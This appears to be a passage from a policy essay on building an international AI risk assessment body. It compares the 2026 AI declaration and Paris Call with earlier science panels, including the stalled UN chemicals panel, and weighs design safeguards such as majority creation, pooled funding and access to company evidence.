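Stubb and Støre did not settle where the institution should sit. Stubb told Politico he would personally prefer a body within the UN system similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take it up, since both are smaller and more focused.

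### From New York to the Paris Call

Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the declaration the day it appeared. The most concrete follow-up came on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security cites the September declaration by name. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories.

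| | September declaration | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| States | 20, with the European Commission | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway |
| Companies | None | 10, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | A common framework for evaluation, with independent evaluators |
| Sharing evidence | Reports of serious incidents | Incident reports and a public repository of non-sensitive test results |
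| New institution | Explore creating one | Study a mechanism for international cooperation |

All six states except France had also signed in September, but most of the September signatories did not join this time. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone sent leaders to the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but did not sign. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part without signing. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that China, Google and Meta were absent. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. The signatories did not agree on shared limits for risk.

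The repository could help both Bengio's Report and the UN panel, which have had to rely on whatever companies decide to publish. The signatories agreed to use a standard format so that readers could compare companies' results. Companies will probably still have a large say in what counts as sensitive, and the repository will have gaps as long as Google and Meta stay out.

The Paris signatories left the Call open to others. Governments may next discuss the idea of an institution during Britain's coming G20 presidency, when its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which normally works by consensus.

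## What the cases share, and how an AI assessment body could withstand opposition

The G20, where Britain hopes to broker an agreement on AI, normally works by consensus. That rule stopped both geoengineering proposals and has held up the science review for biological weapons. But the IPCC has worked by consensus since 1988, and a panel created by majority vote can still lack the evidence it needs. The table compares ten attempts. A dash means governments never settled the point.

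| Attempt | Rule for creation | Who picks the experts | Who approves the text | Who pays | Main opponents | Where they blocked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation committee, 1955 | Unanimous vote | Each member state | The committee | UN | None openly; the testing powers joined | Scope | Still at work |
| Climate panel, 1988 | Decision by two UN agencies | A Bureau elected by governments | Governments, line by line | Governments, voluntarily | Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others | Text, timetable and budget | Six cycles finished; no dates for the seventh |
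| Farming assessment, 2004 | Agreement among governments | A mixed bureau | Governments, with reservations | Governments and international bodies | United States, Canada, Australia; biotechnology companies | Text and use | Finished in 2008; no successor |
| Geoengineering, 2019 | Consensus | — | — | — | United States, Saudi Arabia | Creation and scope | Withdrawn |
| COVID-19 origins group, 2021 | Decision by WHO's head | WHO's head | The experts | WHO | China; in part Germany and the United States | Evidence | One hypothesis untested |
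| Biological weapons review, 2022 | Consensus | Review Conference (draft) | The experts (draft) | Member states (draft) | Russia, Iran | Creation | Not yet created |
| International AI Safety Report, 2023 | Decision by Britain | Britain chose the chair | The chair | Britain | United States, from 2026 | Use | Still published |
| Geoengineering, 2024 | Consensus | — | — | — | United States, Saudi Arabia; for other reasons, the African Group | Creation and scope | Withdrawn |
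| Nuclear war panel, 2024 | Majority, 136 to 3 | UN Secretary-General | The experts | UN | Russia, Britain, France | Creation | Report due in 2027 |
| UN AI panel, 2025 | Adopted without a vote | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The experts | UN and donors | United States, Paraguay | Choice of members | First reports published |

### Four explanations of the outcomes

Four things might explain these results: the decision rule, the opponents' power, the breadth of the coalition behind the proposal, and fear that an assessment would make the technology respectable.

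The decision rule best explains which proposals were blocked. All three proposals that failed or stalled at creation needed consensus, and none failed where a majority or an official could decide. The UN AI panel passed without a vote, but delegates knew that the General Assembly could have held one. The IPCC fits this explanation worst, because any member can object to any sentence, yet it has finished six rounds of reports. Under consensus, a state can stop the work, but it still needs a reason to do so. Sponsors also choose their forum with the likely votes in mind. Ireland and New Zealand took their nuclear study to a committee that decides by majority, where they could expect to win, so their success may be partly due to the support they had rather than to the rule.

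Power matters less than one might expect when states try to stop a panel from being created. The nuclear war panel is the clearest example. Its three opponents all hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and two of them reportedly lobbied their allies, but they still lost heavily. The African Group has far less military and economic power, yet it helped determine the outcome of the second geoengineering text. Power matters more once the experts are at work. China could withhold patient records because it held them, and American debts to the UN affect every panel that depends on the regular budget.

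A broad coalition helps where governments can vote, but it may achieve nothing where decisions require consensus. The biological weapons review therefore fits this explanation worst. Most delegations wanted the review and none of Russia's usual allies publicly defended its objection, but the talks still stopped. The International AI Safety Report also fits poorly, but for the opposite reason, since one government was enough to start it.

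The fear that an assessment will make a technology respectable explains the African Group's position on geoengineering but little else in the table. The nuclear war panel is again the worst fit, since three nuclear-armed states voted against the study while campaigners who want to abolish the weapons supported it. A more common fear is that an assessment will lead to rules. This fits what the United States said about the AI panel and the position of the oil producers that want the IPCC's mitigation report delayed.

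These explanations apply at different stages. Fear of what a report might lead to helps predict who will object. The decision rule then determines whether one objection is enough, and the size of the coalition matters mainly if a vote is possible. After that, the outcome depends on who holds the records and who pays.

Ten cases can't prove this. The table includes only cases that somebody fought over, so it leaves out panels that governments set up quietly and then left alone. Seven of the ten began in 2019 or later, a bad period for cooperation between large states, and the United States was among the opponents in six. Several attempts are unfinished. Much of the evidence on motives comes from the opponents' critics, because the opponents said little. Comparing four explanations with ten hand-picked cases will nearly always produce some pattern, so it is worth testing this one on a case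 that wasn't used to form it.

### The chemicals panel: a failed session in 2024

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, like those for climate and biodiversity. Governments have registered more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures, most with little or no safety data. If the decision rule matters as much as the ten cases suggest, a panel that governments run by consensus is likely to have trouble at every stage that requires a decision from them, including after its creation.

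A working group was supposed to finish designing the panel in Geneva in June 2024. More than 550 delegates attended, but after five days they could not agree on an 18-page founding document (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2024, *Summary of the Third Session of the Ad Hoc Open-ended Working Group*). Some governments wanted every decision on substance to require consensus, while others wanted to allow a vote if all efforts to reach consensus had failed. They also argued over whether the text should require the panel to "ensure" consensus or to "find" it.

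The consensus rule also governed these talks, and individual states used it to hold up agreement. One objected to the proposals on finance and partnerships, so both entire sections went into square brackets. Saudi Arabia bracketed a description of the panel's work as "prevention focused", although many delegates insisted that everyone had already accepted it. Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Bahrain and the State of Palestine opposed a proposal by WHO and UNEP to run the secretariat together, and even opposed gathering more information about it.

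Obstruction was only part of the problem. Until the Wednesday, delegates spent much of their time on matters the panel could have settled after its creation, as the IPCC and IPBES had done. Some said that nobody had clearly told them what the founding document had to contain. The WHO proposal arrived midweek, and many delegates had no instructions on it. Some Western negotiators faced restrictions on speaking to Russian delegates, so a former negotiator carried messages between them. Allan and colleagues also report that some participants saw "stalling tactics" familiar from other negotiations.

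Negotiators nearly resolved one dispute that everyone had expected to be difficult. African and Latin American countries wanted the panel to help with technology and money, while the European Union wanted to pay mainly for experts to take part. The three groups talked informally and produced a joint text within two days. They disagreed about how much help to give, but all of them wanted the panel to exist.

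### Who may advise on chemicals

Industry influence caused a separate argument. Manufacturers often hold the data on how toxic their own products are, as the French policy institute IDDRI (2025) points out, so the panel needs cooperation from the companies whose products it assesses. In Geneva, delegates debated whether experts should declare past interests as well as current ones, and whether the requirement should cover only "significant and relevant" interests.

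Campaigners wanted strict rules on conflicts of interest. Therese Karlsson of IPEN, a network of groups that work on toxic pollution, said that the IPCC went for years without a conflict-of-interest policy and that this "really hurt their credibility" (quoted in IPEN's *UN chemicals panel talks end with little progress*). She asked how anyone could trust a recommendation from a person who gains from it. But a strict rule could exclude the chemists who know most about a product, and the UN AI panel has the same difficulty with company employees.

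### From creation to a first plenary without rules

Governments established the panel on 20 June 2025 in Punta del Este, Uruguay. IISD's *Panel fulfils science policy trifecta to tackle triple planetary crisis* reports that the working group had reached "sufficient consensus" to send its drafts forward. Russia had repeatedly insisted on consensus, and the United States and Argentina had wanted to remove references to gender, but IDDRI records that none of them opposed the final text.

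The sponsors had made large concessions to get this far. The panel needs consensus to decide matters of substance or change its rules, and may vote only on procedure. Down To Earth's *UN countries form global science panel on chemical pollution* reported that governments had failed to adopt the protection of health and the environment as the panel's objective. Governments also left the rules of procedure and the conflict-of-interest policy for the first plenary.

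That meeting, in Geneva in February 2026, lasted five days. Delegates agreed on 12 of 50 draft rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026) says they did not adopt an agenda or a report, choose a seat for the secretariat, set up a trust fund or schedule the next meeting. Some delegates asked how the chair could close a session he had never formally opened.

A contest for two empty seats on the panel's bureau caused much of this. The bureau has two members from each UN region, and Russia, Ukraine and the Czech Republic all wanted the Eastern European seats. If the panel had borrowed the UN Environment Assembly's rules for the week, members could have voted on the candidates, but Russia would not accept a vote that its nominee might lose. Colombia moved to borrow the rules anyway, with wide support. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed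 the motion, as did Russia, Brazil, Argentina, Mauritius and several others. They argued that a new panel should be independent and finish its own rules before doing anything else. Some of these countries had no candidate of their own, so the argument was not only a way to protect Russia's nominee.

The trust fund failed in a similar way. Russia proposed a group to set it up, but then joined Saudi Arabia and India in rejecting a one-paragraph decision because the plenary would have had to use borrowed rules to adopt it. Other proposals would have slowed the panel's later work, including one that would have required two-thirds of the members to agree before an observer could speak.

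*Science Sidelined*, from the ocean charity OceanCare, blamed obstruction by a few countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin was less certain, and listed geopolitics, economic interests and a wish to hold back pollution science as possible causes. One observer thought the first assessments could "very ambitiously" appear in 2030.

The chair tried again with an informal meeting in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026, which 90 members attended. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* announces an online briefing on the results for 14 December. The first session has not yet resumed, more than four years after governments asked for the panel.

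The chemicals panel mostly supports the decision rule as an explanation, although the consensus requirement did not prevent the panel's creation. Governments managed to create it by postponing the hardest questions, and each postponed question gave objectors another chance. Broad support did little to help. No one argued that studying pollution would legitimize it.

Governments founded both the chemicals panel and the UN AI panel without rules of procedure, yet the AI panel published a preliminary report four months after its first meeting. Its 40 experts could settle their own working methods, whereas the chemicals panel has to wait for a plenary of governments to do so. Gaps in the founding text are therefore much less dangerous if the experts have the power to fill them.

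### A worked example: a state that hosts AI developers

Suppose one state is home to four of the five companies that build the most advanced AI models. Its government opposes an international assessment because it expects the findings to lead to regulation. Other governments are considering three designs. The first is a treaty body that works by consensus and approves its reports line by line. The second is a panel of experts that the UN General Assembly appoints by majority vote. The third is a report by a group of scientists, funded by 20 willing governments.

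| Blocking point | Consensus treaty body | Panel appointed by majority | Coalition-funded report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | One objection stops it | The state needs a majority | The state has no say |
| Scope | It trades its consent for exclusions | Sponsors may drop subjects to avoid a vote | It can press individual members |
| Choice of members | It can hold up the whole list | It needs a majority to reject the list | It can discourage its own scientists |
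| Access to evidence | It can refuse unless the treaty requires sharing | It can refuse | It can refuse, but members may question companies that sell to them |
| Approval of the text | It can remove sentences | It can only comment | It can only comment |
| Money | It can block the budget | It can pay late | It can press the largest donor |
| Use of the report | It finds wording it approved hard to disown | It can say that others outvoted it | It can call the report foreign |

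The treaty body is the hardest of the three designs to create, so it would fail first. Its sponsors could go ahead without the opposing state, but they would then have a panel on AI with no claim on four of the five companies. If they persuade the state to join, they will probably have to accept exclusions, starting with military uses. After that, the state can hold up the rules, the list of experts and the budget, as members of the chemicals panel have done. Yet the treaty body would be the most valuable design if it worked, because only it could place a legal duty on the opposing state to share evidence.

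If its sponsors have the votes, a panel appointed by majority can survive opposition to its creation, the choice of its members and the approval of its text. It fails when it needs access to evidence. The experts can ask the four companies for unpublished safety tests, but the companies can refuse, and the state can forbid them to comply. Withholding money harms the panel more slowly. If the panel costs 10 million dollars a year and the opposing state owes a fifth of the shared budget, non-payment removes about 2 million, assuming that the UN spreads the shortfall evenly. When the report appears, the state can repeat that it voted against the panel.

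The coalition's report is the quickest to start and the hardest to stop by formal means. How well it withstands pressure depends on how the members share the cost. If 20 governments each give half a million dollars, losing one removes 5 percent of the budget. If one host government gives 8 million and the other 19 share the remaining 2 million, an opposing state can remove 80 percent of the budget by persuading the host to withdraw. The report is also the easiest to dismiss, because most countries had no part in commissioning it.

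A coalition may do somewhat better than the UN at getting evidence if it includes large markets. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks the companies that sign it to estimate and model systemic risks, and a coalition that includes the EU could ask to see those estimates. They might not settle much, because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes, the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts do not agree on what those methods are.

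Even if the assessment body had full access, an opposing state could dispute its findings without saying anything false. Companies mostly design their tests to compare models under controlled conditions, and the results do not translate easily into the chance of harm outside the laboratory. Nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against past cases, as engineers do with flood models, because no such catastrophe has happened.

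### What each safeguard costs

**Creation by majority** prevents any single state from vetoing a panel, but it does not commit the states that voted against it to anything. It protects a panel most when the margin is wide. A vote of 97 to 96 would create a panel as legally as a vote of 136 to 3, but nearly half of the voting states could then reject its work.

Experts who serve in a **personal capacity** can agree on findings that their governments dislike. But even if they promise to take no instructions, they can still face pressure from an employer or a government at home, and outsiders may not believe the promise. Ukraine objected to the Russian member of the AI panel because of his professional ties, which no promise could remove. Because the experts serve personally, their agreement also does not commit any government.

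**Publication without approval** protects a report's text and release date. Since 1997, UNEP's global environment outlook had come with a summary that governments negotiated line by line. In October 2025, they could not agree on one. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, according to minutes seen by AFP and reported on TerraDaily. Other countries objected to wording on gender, conflict and harmful subsidies. UNEP published the outlook anyway, but governments could distance themselves from it.

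This loss seems worth accepting for AI, because a finding that arrives two years late may describe models that nobody uses any more. A panel could publish its report on a fixed date and let governments negotiate a summary afterwards. The report would remain published even if they failed to agree. Governments would have less influence than at the IPCC, and some would refuse to negotiate because they could no longer change the report.

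**Pooled funding for several years** makes it harder for a state to use the budget to obstruct a panel. The IPCC said in March 2026 that its voluntary trust fund pays for representatives and scientists from developing countries to take part, so a shortage of money threatens the panel's claim to fairness as well as its schedule. Five-year pledges, paid into one fund that the experts control, would avoid an annual fight over money, but many parliaments approve spending one year at a time. At the 2024 chemicals talks, some delegates wanted to ban donations earmarked for particular activities, and others replied that some funders' procedures allow only earmarked donations. A ban protects the experts from donors' preferences but leaves them with less money.

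**Public disclosure of interests** is the easiest of these measures to adopt. The Council on Foreign Relations found that four of the AI panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. A reader who knows this can check whether those four worked on a chapter about their employers. But disclosure gives opponents things to complain about, and some good candidates will refuse to publish their finances. It also does little good without a rule on when a member has to leave the discussion.

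**Agreed access to company evidence** matters most for AI and is the hardest to obtain. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", which means showing different amounts to different readers. A company might publish its main test results, show the panel the full records in confidence, and let a few evaluators run their own tests on the model. The panel could then report that it had checked a claim without revealing a method that criminals could copy.

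The agreement would weaken the panel's credibility, because readers would have to trust experts who had seen evidence they could not show. A company could also use confidentiality to keep an embarrassing result out of the report, unless the agreement lets the panel publish its conclusions without the company's permission. And the agreement would last only as long as the company's own government allowed it, since an export-control order can end access overnight.

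Some of these safeguards also work against each other, and a panel that adopts all of them in full may be independent but underfunded and badly informed. Governments pay more readily for reports they can influence, so publishing without their approval makes multi-year funding harder to raise. Strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude the insiders who could tell the panel which company records to request.

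### The case for keeping opponents inside

Most of these safeguards are based on the assumption that an assessment benefits when its opponents cannot stop it. There is a serious argument that this gets the priorities wrong, and it probably applies to AI more than to any other technology.

Governments commission an assessment so that somebody will act on it. Only a few states could restrain the companies that build the most advanced models, and an opponent of the assessment may well be one of them. A report that convinces a hundred governments with no such companies may change less than a blander one that the United States and China have both approved. Other states can also quote an approved report back to a government that approved it but is reluctant to act.

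Opponents also hold evidence. The states testing nuclear weapons gave the 1955 radiation committee measurements that outsiders could not have collected, and the farming assessment lost a source of corrections when the biotechnology companies left. Opponents who argue within a panel must also give reasons, and some will be good. The African Group had a fair point about who would select the evidence on geoengineering, and Kenya has one about the time its scientists need.

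A state that has kept its seat can also become helpful after an election changes its government, without having to rejoin. The Brussels Times' *EU backs 'science-based multilateralism' at chemical pollution forum* (2026) reports that President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the IPCC and IPBES on 7 January 2026. A month later, an American delegate attended the chemicals plenary and supported the chair's plan to resume the session. If the panel had been founded over American objections, she might not have been there.

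The argument for keeping opponents inside the process is strongest when they want something from it. In 1955 the nuclear testing powers wanted to reassure the public, so they had a reason to let the committee finish. A state that wants no report has no such reason, and a seat only gives it more chances to delay. The two empty places on the chemicals bureau show how little it takes to delay the work. Keeping opponents inside also means that the countries that most need a shared account of the facts have to wait for it.

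A panel can include opposing governments without giving them a veto. Governments could nominate experts, comment on drafts and publish signed replies in the report, but not change the publication date or remove findings. The replies would show readers what each government disputes, and a government that had answered the draft could hardly claim later that it was unaware of the findings. This would keep much of the benefit of involving opponents, including their corrections and perhaps some of their data. But it would not give the sponsors a text that opponents had agreed to, because a government is bound by its consent only if it was free to refuse.
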